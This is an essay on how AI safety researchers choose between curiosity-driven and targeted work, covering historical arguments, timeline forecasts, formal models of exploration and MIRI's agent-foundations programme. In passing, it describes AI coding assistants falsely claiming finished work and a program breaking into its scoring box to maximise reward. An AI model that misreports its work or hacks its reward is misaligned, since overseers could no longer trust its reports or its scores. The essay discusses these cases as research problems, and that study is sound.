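# Choosing research topics in AI safety: following curiosity or targeting the goal

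## The two policies and the terms of the debate

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Many people in the field expect systems far more capable than today's. They do not know when these systems will arrive, and they want answers before then. They disagree about how to choose research topics in the meantime.

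Suppose a researcher has two possible projects and time for only one. She has noticed that neural networks starting from different random settings often end up with similar internal structure, and she does not understand why. Nobody has asked for an explanation, and she cannot say how anyone would use one. Her other project is a test that would catch AI coding assistants when they claim to have done work they have not done. A company could run it next month. If she has thirty years, she can do both projects in either order, but she may have only two years.

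In curiosity-driven research, the researcher chooses a question because it puzzles her, whether or not the answer would be useful. In targeted research, she chooses it because she expects the answer to serve a stated goal. Most people work somewhere between these two policies. Someone might, for example, pick a topic for its usefulness and then follow whatever puzzles them within it. The labels describe how a person chooses, so two people can run the same experiment under different policies. One researcher might study the similarity between networks because it puzzles her, while a colleague studies it because he hopes that, if it holds, inspectors could examine one network closely and learn about many others. He has what the field calls a theory of change, a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to the outcome it is meant to bring about.

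### The older argument about free inquiry

The case for her puzzle is much older than AI. The American educator Abraham Flexner gave a famous version of it in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). He recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Marconi, for the radio. Flexner answered that Marconi was inevitable and that the credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who made the decisive calculations about electricity and magnetism in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected the predicted waves in 1887 and 1888. Neither man had any use in mind. Flexner held that most of the discoveries that later benefited mankind came about in this way. He granted that complete freedom would waste money and shelter some harmless cranks, but he thought this trivial compared with the benefits of bacteriology alone.

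Flexner listed successes but did not count the puzzles that led nowhere, so his evidence cannot show what curiosity yields on average. His successes were also slow; 22 years passed between Maxwell's calculations and Hertz's first detection. Flexner also accepted that targeted work is sometimes the right choice. Insulin, and the liver extract that treats pernicious anaemia, came from scientists who saw that others had gathered enough "useless" knowledge to make it time for practical questions. Someone who accepts everything in his essay can therefore still ask whether AI safety has gathered enough knowledge for targeted work.

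Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, offered a mechanism in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined many helpers who must finish a large jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If each helper works alone on an equal share of the pieces, they get almost nowhere, because few pieces in any share fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can do no more than that person can think of. The helpers finish fastest when they work in sight of one another, so that each time someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. Scientists do this when they read each other's results and choose their own problems. Since nobody knows the final picture, Polanyi thought it impossible to steer science towards public benefit from outside: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." On a BBC panel in January 1945, he and Bertrand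 Russell could not think of any technical use for the theory of relativity, then forty years old. Polanyi counted the atomic bomb, which came within months, as the first such use.

Polanyi was defending the scientist's freedom to choose problems against central planning. A free scientist may choose a problem because it is useful, so his jigsaw analogy is a stronger argument against a central office that assigns topics than against a researcher who sets herself a goal. He also made an exception for emergencies, in which scientists willingly turn to tasks of public interest, and many people in AI safety think they are in an emergency.

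Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, by contrast pressed his colleagues to work on important problems. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) recalled joining the chemists' lunch table and asking what the important problems of their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. He had to find other people to eat with after he eventually asked the chemists why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important.

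Hamming's support for targeting was qualified. He called a problem important only if someone had a reasonable attack on it, which excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, however much money they would be worth. He also thought that fame ruins scientists by making them go straight for the big result instead of continuing to work on small problems that can grow into large ones. In his account, the best scientists know between ten and twenty important problems and wait for an idea that bears on one of them, then drop everything else to pursue it. This policy combines wandering with a list of targets. Hamming's evidence for it is anecdotes from his career, and not all of them clearly support it. The one chemist who told him that his questions had been worth thinking about, and who soon afterwards became head of his department, had thought about them all summer but had not changed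 his research.

The immunologist Peter Medawar thought the choice of a problem should depend heavily on whether the scientist can expect to solve it. The writer Arthur Koestler had complained that scientists do not seem to tackle the big, hard questions, and AI safety researchers now make the same complaint about one another. Medawar (1967), in *The Art of the Soluble*, replied that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence. Taylor (1991), in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*, quotes him at length, including the line "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." Medawar also thought that curiosity was not a sufficient reason to choose a problem. In a passage that appears in Chemistry World's *Why working on something that’s just ‘interesting’ is not enough*, he observed that almost any problem becomes interesting to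 someone who studies it in enough depth. If that is right, a researcher's fascination with the networks she studies is poor evidence that they deserve her time, because she would have come to feel the same about something else.

Medawar acknowledged that his rule left out some of the most important problems in biology, which had not yet reached the agenda of practical research. Biologists could leave these to their successors, but people working against a deadline may need the answers to such problems themselves.

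Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, wrote in 1945 that basic research goes on without thought of practical ends, and policymakers came to picture a single line with pure science at one end and applied science at the other. The political scientist Donald Stokes objected to this picture, which underlay the whole debate. *Completing the Bush Model* argues that Louis Pasteur belongs at both ends of the line, because he wanted to understand disease at the most fundamental level and also to deal with anthrax in sheep, spoilage in milk and rabies in people. Stokes therefore drew two axes, one for the search for understanding and one for considerations of use. Niels Bohr, who worked on the structure of the atom, is high only on understanding, Thomas Edison is high only on use, and Pasteur is high on both. Edison's focus on use may have made him miss a major discovery. He once noticed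 a strange effect in a heated filament, wrote it in his notebook and went on with the lighting business. Stokes suggested that if Edison had stopped to consider the effect, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of the electron.

Stokes based a programme for science policy on this scheme in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). An individual researcher can use it to see when she has to choose between the two policies. With a project of Pasteur's kind, she can follow her curiosity and serve her goal at the same time. She has to choose when she cannot find such a project, or when her curiosity about a useful project starts to lead her away from the goal. How often this happens varies by field, and there are reasons to think it happens often in AI safety.

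### Why AI safety sharpens the choice

Pasteur could test his anthrax vaccine by vaccinating sheep and seeing which ones died. Alignment researchers can't yet run such a trial for the case that worries them most, a system able to do enormous damage if it pursues the wrong things. By the time anyone can test a method on such a system, a failure may be beyond repair. Until then, they work on proxy tasks, which can be done and measured today and stand in for the goal they can't yet test. A researcher who targets the goal may do well on her proxy for years and learn only at the end that it was a poor substitute.

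This weakens the usual case for targeting, which assumes that someone who aims at a goal can see her misses and correct them. But it does not show that curiosity works better, because a curious researcher relies on other people to find a use for her result later, and they may not find one in time.

Poor feedback also allows the streetlight effect, which is searching where it is easy to look instead of where the thing sought is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped them elsewhere. Targeted researchers fall into it when they mistake the measurable part of a problem for the whole. Curious researchers can too, since an elegant, solvable puzzle is pleasant to work on whether or not it matters. Medawar's advice keeps a scientist productive, but it can also keep her working on problems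 because they are easy to study. This partly explains the appeal of the opposite view, held for years by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, that people too confused about a subject to aim well should follow their curiosity until they are less confused.

A research result can also do harm. The same finding can contribute both to safety and to capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. If the researcher explains why networks come to resemble each other, an inspector might use the explanation to look inside them, and an engineer might use it to train stronger ones. The engineer's use would leave everyone in safety research less time to do their work. Flexner thought scientists were no more to blame for the military use of their discoveries than for an earthquake. A safety researcher cannot easily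 take that view, because she does the work to prevent harm. She therefore has some duty to think about how her results might be used, even when she is following a puzzle, if only by asking who else would want the answer.

### How long the field has

In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until AI systems reach some level of capability. Timelines published in 2026 differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

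The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is at the short end of the range of forecasts. It is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. According to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), the group's first-quarter update moved its headline median from late 2029 to mid-2028, while Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his own from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, shortened the estimates only slightly but introduced a new method for making them.

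The method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift, and using it instead of 2 delays the result by only two years, to 2030. The forecast depends much more on the assumption that the doubling will continue at its present pace. Part of the evidence for that pace comes from surveys of employees at Anthropic, an AI company, who put their own uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The forecasters suspect that these estimates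 are too high.

The long end comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its definition was strict: a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists had to predict when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists.

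| Forecast | Event | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by comparison with *AI 2027* | Automated Coder | Progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace | Mid-2027 |
| The same | Automated Coder | Progress continues at 60% of that pace | Early 2028 |
| The same, Brendan Halstead's own forecast | Automated Coder | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
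| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 2050 |
| The same, median superforecaster | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 2047 |

The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not the date by which the median expert thinks AGI is more likely than not. Multiplying the panel's medians gives a rough estimate of about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

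Much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts comes from their different definitions. A company could automate all its programming in 2028 even if other professions weren't automated for decades. But some real disagreement remains. The AI Futures forecasters also track a later milestone, AI that matches the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Halstead thinks this is quite unlikely to come more than five years after the Automated Coder, once he allows for AI that also automates hardware research. His numbers imply a date in the mid-2030s, about fifteen years before the panel's median. Politics may explain part of that difference, since the AI Futures group excludes any deliberate slowdown from its forecasts, while the panelists were free to expect one.

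One early check favoured the faster view. The institute's experts predicted that, by the end of 2026, the best AI model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. This evidence is about software, so it is more relevant to the Automated Coder than to the many other occupations in the institute's definition.

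Some safety research might have to be ready well before either milestone, and some might still be useful afterwards, so neither is a deadline in itself. But the dates change what the researcher can reasonably hope for from her puzzle. If it took as long to yield a useful result as Maxwell's calculations took to reach Hertz's laboratory, the result would arrive in 2048. That is just before the expert panel's median date, and more than a decade after the date by which AI Futures' Halstead thinks the Automated Coder is 80% likely to have arrived. The researcher's test for coding assistants would be useful on either forecast, though on the longer one it would probably go out of date along with the assistants she designed it for.

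## Simple models of when to explore and when to target

Even if the researcher knew when powerful AI would arrive, she would still have to decide what to do first. Philosophers and computer scientists have built models of choices like hers, most simple enough to work through by hand. The answers depend heavily on the models' assumptions, some of which fit AI safety much better than others.

### The order of the steps

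Suppose the researcher pursues her colleague's hope that inspectors could learn about many networks by examining one closely. In part A of the project, she writes software that catalogues the internal components of a single network, which takes one month and has a 90% chance of success. In part B, she looks for a reliable way to match the components of one network with those of another, which takes two months and has a 20% chance of success. Inspectors would need both. She can start with either part, because she can try B on a few components that other people have already described.

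The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt begins a project with whichever step gives him the most information per unit of time. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), he explains that he used to finish the easy parts first, then hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan, including the finished parts. He would advise her against starting with A just because she knows how to do it and would have something to show after a month.

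If a step takes c months and succeeds with probability p, and she finds out only at the end whether it worked, she should start with the step that has the higher (1 − p)/c, the chance of failure per month of work. This is 0.1/1 = 0.1 for A and 0.8/2 = 0.4 for B, so B should come first. The average times confirm this. If she starts with A, she spends one month on it and goes on to B 90% of the time, for an average of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 months. If she starts with B, she spends two months on it and goes on to A 20% of the time, for an average of 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 months. Her chance of completing both parts is 18% in either case. Starting with B saves time because B usually fails, and when it does she doesn't have to write the software. If she had a supply of similar projects and moved to the next one after each failure, she could expect a complete success about every 12 months with B first and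 every 16 months with A first.

Steinhardt's rule is different from doing the hardest part first. Suppose B took ten years instead of two months and still had a 20% chance of success. Its chance of failure per month would drop to 0.8/120, or less than 0.01, and she should start with A. The rule therefore supports starting with the field's deepest problem only if researchers can tell fairly soon that an attempt has failed.

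The best order also depends on when a failure becomes visible. Steinhardt compares an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time with a hard one that takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If he learns the outcome of a task only at the end, he should do the easy one first, because this saves him 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the other order. If a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment while he works, he should start with the task that has the higher −ln(p)/c, where p is the probability of success and c is the time the task takes. The hard task then scores slightly higher.

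Steinhardt therefore looks for quick ways to learn that a step is hopeless before he carries it out, which he calls de-risking. For example, before preparing a large dataset, he would download a few thousand examples and read some of them. The researcher might spend a week matching a few components by hand. If this revealed half of the cases in which B is going to fail, she would stop after that week 40% of the time, and the average time spent on the project would fall from 2.2 months to 1.65.

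Steinhardt's evidence that this works is his own record. After more than a year of little progress, he changed his approach and then completed a project every four months on average, though he had changed other things as well. *Exploit or Explore?* provides evidence on a larger scale, from structural biology. It examines how laboratories divided their experimental trials among more than 300,000 projects, each an attempt to find the three-dimensional structure of a molecule. In simulations where the laboratories did not explore, their output and citations were substantially lower. The result depends on the simulation, and these laboratories could tell whether they had obtained a structure.

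Steinhardt admits that the probabilities are guesses. Bad guesses matter little in the researcher's case, because B still comes first unless its chance of success is above 80% or it takes more than eight months. The order depends much more on the assumption that A is worthless without B.

Suppose instead that other researchers would use her catalogue software even if nobody could match components across networks. Say the complete project is worth 10 and the software alone is worth 2, which is enough to justify a month's work. She will now write the software even if B fails, so starting with B always takes three months. Starting with A still takes 2.8 months on average, because she can skip B if A fails. Starting with A is now better, even without a deadline.

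A deadline strengthens the case for starting with A. Suppose there is an even chance that nothing she does after the first month will matter, and that otherwise she has time for everything. If she starts with A and the deadline comes early, her expected value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the deadline does not come early, it is 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) = 3.24. The average is 2.52. If she starts with B, she gets nothing in the first case and the same 3.24 in the second, for an average of 1.62. AI research assistants may change both her deadline and the number of months each part takes, but the comparison works the same way.

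Some of the disagreement over priorities in AI safety is about how much partial protections are worth on their own. People who think these protections reduce the danger have a reason to develop them early. Others think they are worthless without the hard part of the problem, which nobody yet knows how to do. People who hold this view should want to test the hard part first, as long as they can test it quickly.

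The assumption that a researcher can recognise failure holds less well in AI safety. Steinhardt points out that a failed experiment usually rules out only one of perhaps a thousand versions of an idea, so he asks why it failed in order to rule out more. In alignment, a method may also succeed on every proxy task and still fail on the systems that matter. The researcher would then count B as a success, write the software, and give inspectors something that does not work.

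### The division of labour

A field with many researchers can pursue both parts, or several rival approaches, at the same time, which raises the question of how many people should work on each. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They all agreed that X-ray crystallography was more likely to reveal it than guesswork with tinker-toy models and, being rational, they all used crystallography. In Kitcher's story they are "still working on the problem," because only the models could have succeeded.

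Kitcher measured the promise of an approach by its chance of success when n people work on it. In one version, this chance rises quickly with the first few people and then levels off. For example, ten researchers might divide between two independent approaches that succeed with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Each new person halves the gap between an approach's chance of success and its ceiling, which is 0.6 for the first approach and 0.3 for the second. The chance that at least one approach succeeds is one minus the chance that both fail.

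| On the first approach | On the second | First succeeds | Second succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

The first approach looks better to all ten researchers, because a person working alone on it has a 30% chance of success, against 15% on the second. If each of them picks the better approach, all ten end up on the first (the top row), although the field would do best with six people on the first and four on the second. More than half of the possible gain comes from moving one person to the second approach, because the tenth researcher on the first adds almost nothing.

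Kitcher thought ambition could bring a field closer to the best split between approaches. Suppose the researchers care only about a prize for the discovery, and everyone in the successful group has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten work on the first approach, each has a 6% chance of the prize, while anyone who moves alone to the second has a 15% chance. People keep moving until nobody gains by it, which leaves seven on the first approach and three on the second. The field's chance of success is then 70%, only slightly below the best it could achieve. This calculation leaves out the possibility that both approaches succeed. If each group is equally likely to take the prize in that case, the field settles at eight and two, with a 69% chance of success.

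Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, however close the others were. Strevens explained the rule as a way of spreading researchers across projects that benefits society, and argued that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first.

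A second success on the same problem might add a good deal in AI safety, where a failure may be irreversible. A second method of detecting dangerous systems could catch one that the first missed, and another group's confirmation that the first method works would also be useful. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, and that Kitcher's and Strevens's case for the rule depends on strong assumptions about how far findings can be replicated. If AI safety rewarded only first discoveries, the field could distribute its researchers well across projects and still leave their results unchecked.

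Many people in AI safety care more about the outcome than about a prize, and they can reach the best split without one. Each person can switch approaches whenever doing so would raise the field's chance of success. If all ten start on the first approach, these moves lead to six on the first and four on the second. Kitcher called this an altruistic ideal of rationality, rather different from the one philosophers usually discuss. This works only if each person knows where the others are working. If all ten read the same report that the second approach was neglected and moved there together, the field's chance of success would fall to 0.30.

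Curiosity can also keep people on an approach that looks worse. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that continents could not drift, because the forces required would be impossibly large. The geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness. But a fascinating puzzle, unlike a prize, does not become less attractive as more people pursue it. If the same puzzle fascinates all ten researchers, they will all work on it, just as Kitcher's chemists crowded into crystallography.

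How much a field gains by splitting depends first on how the approaches are related. The table is for independent approaches. Kitcher assumed that the two could not both succeed, which simplified his algebra, and on that assumption the same 6/4 split has a 0.87 chance of success. At the other extreme, if the second approach can work only if the first can, because both depend on the same guess about what future systems will be like, splitting gains nothing and the chance stays at about 0.60. A new approach to AI safety therefore helps most when it could still work if the popular ones turned out to rest on a mistake. This is a fair argument for letting some people follow their curiosity, provided that they do not share the mistake.

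Splitting can do harm if a few people make little progress by themselves. In another version of the model, Kitcher let the chance of success rise slowly at first, then faster as the group grows, and then level off. If each approach needs all ten researchers to reach its full promise, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 0.60 with everyone on the first and only 0.45 with a 6/4 split. When a group smaller than the whole field would be enough, Kitcher noted that one researcher who switches to a neglected approach cannot make it worthwhile, but a laboratory director who brings the whole laboratory along can. The advice to spread out is therefore much weaker for AI safety work that needs a team of engineers and a lot of computing than for work that one person can do alone, such as a proof or a conceptual argument.

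Kitcher also assumed that researchers know their chances, which he defended as an idealisation. The philosopher Michael Weisberg has criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models with Ryan Muldoon. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he describes research approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists learn only by exploring it. This is closer to the situation in AI safety, where people disagree about whether some approaches have any chance at all. If all ten researchers accept chances of 0.6 and 0.3, they can work out the best split. If half of them think the figures are the other way round, they will split roughly in half without any plan, and according to the table they will do nearly as well as possible. Disagreement about which approach is best may therefore keep researchers from crowding into one approach, even when one side is wrong.

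### Search without an objective

Kitcher's chemists knew what they were looking for and which methods they might use, but a researcher who follows a puzzle often knows neither. In *Abandoning Objectives*, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) tested this kind of search in a simulation and found that it could reach a goal far more reliably than a search that aimed at it.

Lehman and Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by scoring them, keeping those with high scores and making altered copies of these. Each candidate was a small neural network that steered a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time. In the ordinary version, a candidate scored higher the closer its robot ended to the goal. They compared this with novelty search, which scores a candidate only on how different its robot's behaviour is from that of earlier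 robots.

Novelty search works as follows. The program runs each robot and records where it stops. It compares that spot with the stopping places of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest of these places:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the point where the new robot stops, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and the experimenter chooses k. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used squared distance. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, while one that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. If the score passes a threshold, the robot joins the archive. The most novel robots then produce the next ones. The program stops when a robot reaches the goal, but closeness to the goal does not affect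 a robot's score.

The mazes contained dead ends that led close to the goal, while the true route at first led away from it. In the ordinary search, a robot stuck in a dead end scores better than one that has started on the true route, so it has more descendants and the search stays in the dead end. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. In novelty search, a robot that stops in the dead end scores low once several others have stopped there, so the search moves on to places where no robot has stopped before and eventually reaches the goal.

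| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | Not tried |

Both methods always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and the objective-based search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, the objective-based search did no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search also did better when Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. It produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance.

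Removing the maze's outer walls almost eliminated novelty search's advantage. Robots could wander into the empty space outside, where every new stopping place counted as novel but didn't help the search find ways round walls. Objective-based search did no better, so the result doesn't support aiming at the goal either. It does show that novelty search needs an environment where most new behaviours are also steps towards competence. Medawar warned that almost any problem becomes interesting to someone who studies it in depth, which suggests that research has few constraints like the maze's outer walls. A researcher can spend a career producing new results about neural networks without getting closer to making them safe.

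Lehman and Stanley also put some knowledge of the goal into their measure of novelty, because they recorded where each robot stopped and the goal was a place. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, so that two robots on opposite sides of it could look identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. A curious researcher's sense of what counts as a new result plays the same role as the recorded stopping place. She is more likely to find something useful for safety if she notices differences that matter to safety, and she may have learned which ones matter from people with a target.

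The deceptive objective is the part of the model that best fits AI safety. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a searcher learns from measuring progress towards it. Aligning systems far beyond today's is a very ambitious objective, and a method that steadily improves on a proxy task may still lead to a dead end. But nobody has shown that this is happening, and nobody can check, because we don't know where the possible research paths lead.

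The analogy between novelty search and research is weakest in how long a trial takes. Novelty search's successful runs on the hard maze averaged 35,109 trials, each a brief computer simulation. At Steinhardt's improved pace, a researcher would finish six projects in two years, so a thousand researchers would need almost twelve years to try 35,109. People choose their next project with more thought than an algorithm that makes random changes, so they should need far fewer. But a field that expects to have only a few years cannot rely on covering most of the space of possible projects.

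Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than objective-based search. They suggest using it to find a rough solution, then switching to an objective to refine it. They report that when another researcher repeated the maze experiment, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. A safety researcher could do the same, exploring until something looks promising and then setting herself a target. She would have to judge for herself when to switch. The program could test every robot against the goal with no extra work, but she may already have written down the idea the field needs and have no test to distinguish it from the rest.

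## MIRI's research on basic confusions, 2013 to 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent about a decade on theoretical work with no test of success. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, when it took its present name and turned from raising the alarm about AI to mathematical research. Its researchers thought everyone, including themselves, was too confused to aim at a solution, so they studied abstract puzzles about reasoning and choice. Most of these puzzles had no visible connection to any AI system that existed at the time. By 2024 the institute had moved most of its effort elsewhere.

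### Problems that would remain if everything else were easy

MIRI looked for problems that nobody could solve even if the challenge were far simpler than it is. In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares (2015) imagined programmers with a computer the size of Jupiter, whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The computer controls factories and laboratories, and the programmers don't have to care what it takes apart to get the carbon. Soares thought they still wouldn't know what program to write.

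They would know what to write for some other tasks. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A large enough computer could treat every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard the programs that contradict the observations so far and give the answers that the remaining programs predict will score well, with more weight on simpler programs. It wouldn't need to examine how the programs work internally, because it would choose answers only by their predicted scores.

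A diamond maker has no such score. It must find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still find them after it learns that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write a program that does this, however slowly. The programmers could build a box that awards points for diamond, but if the program can break into the box, the highest-scoring plan is probably to do that and set the points to maximum.

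Soares thought most AI researchers were finding practical ways to do what people already knew how to do in principle. MIRI would instead work on problems that nobody knew how to solve even in principle. It chose the ones that mathematicians could start on at once, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely hand over to a machine. The resulting agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave agent foundations its name. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is to be an agent that reasons, chooses and is part of its world. Its questions include how an agent should model a world that contains the agent, how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

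Soares chose topics in a targeted way, starting from the goal and removing difficulties until he reached a simpler problem that still could not be solved. The work looked like free inquiry because it kept so little of the original problem.

Soares did not think testing could replace this kind of understanding. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. Instead of using capacitors, as a human engineer would have, one of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed this, and Soares expected a more powerful search to find more such surprises.

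Soares used historical examples to argue that people can develop the theory first. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what computers could do before any existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfect chess, and by Soares's count it took another forty-six years to get from there to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. Like Flexner's examples, these are all successes, so they are weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. The chess example is also discouraging if time is short, because at the same pace a theoretical advance made in 2015 would not lead to a working system until 2061.

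Soares expected MIRI's theory to be useful whatever design advanced AI took. Since then, language models have learned to discuss carbon atoms and quantum mechanics, although nobody has solved the diamond problem. This is evidence that engineers can build a capable system without such a theory, which is consistent with MIRI's worry that people could build systems they didn't know how to direct.

### Deconfusion

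MIRI later named this kind of work deconfusion, which Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, defined as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." As an example, he recalled wondering at ten how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too. At twenty he no longer was, although he was no better a mathematician than they were, because others had since worked out coherent concepts that he only had to learn.

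Flexner had used Maxwell to show that useless knowledge becomes useful. Soares was more interested in how Maxwell took Michael Faraday's intuitions about electromagnetism, which filled hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and put them into a few equations that other people could learn and build on. Soares thought that researchers' ideas about AI were still at the stage of Faraday's notes. For example, a chess program reasons about a board, and people feel that it would be more dangerous if it reasoned about the real world. But a hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits also reasons about the real world. Soares could not say exactly what the hunter-gatherer's thoughts have that the chess program's lack, and he suspected that the question itself was confused.

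People can build powerful AI despite this confusion. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, and those brains pursue goals that only loosely match what evolution selected for, as birth control shows. Soares feared that engineers who trained AI by trial and error would get a similar mismatch. He thought clearer concepts would let them see the problem in time to avoid it.

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), set in a world that has aeroplanes but lacks Newton's mechanics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there. She is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever. Alfonso cannot see why, since nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she chose cannonballs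 because mathematicians already know how to calculate with them. She argues that anyone able to plot a course to the Moon would find her problem easy, and since it is still unsolved, nobody is close to plotting that course.

Beth's argument is good evidence that something is missing, but weaker evidence that studying cannonballs will supply it. Readers know that it will because they have heard of Newton, whereas nobody knows whether intelligence has a theory as simple as his. Some researchers think that intelligence is too complicated for one, and that any simple theory would have to assume away most of what matters. Defenders of agent foundations answer that motion and life also looked too messy to explain before Newton and Darwin, and that only a handful of people have looked for such a theory of intelligence. Beth admits that it is hard to know in advance which questions are important,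 and that all anyone can do is pick the next manageable problem that confuses them.

From about 2017, MIRI's staff did a second line of work alongside their mathematics, building software to test their intuitions and looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than today's trained networks. They also stopped publishing most of their results, partly because any insight might help people build more capable systems. Soares thought MIRI should spread its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which attaches an upper and a lower bound to each result of a calculation, making the calculation more trustworthy but no faster. But probability theory shaped the methods that led to modern AI, and he could not tell beforehand which of these a new insight would resemble.

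Soares also thought secrecy helped researchers think. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose possible uses they had not yet checked, and said they considered a wider range of ideas in closed meetings. He expected secrecy to reduce outside feedback and make it harder to find staff and donors. MIRI also gave up the advantage of Polanyi's jigsaw helpers, who could see one another's work, since it now worked largely out of sight.

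### Curiosity as a working method

MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski described the central puzzle of this research in a series about embedded agency. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as if it were outside its world, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is smaller than its world, made of the same material, and able to change itself. The last part of the series, *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), is about why anyone should work on this puzzle.

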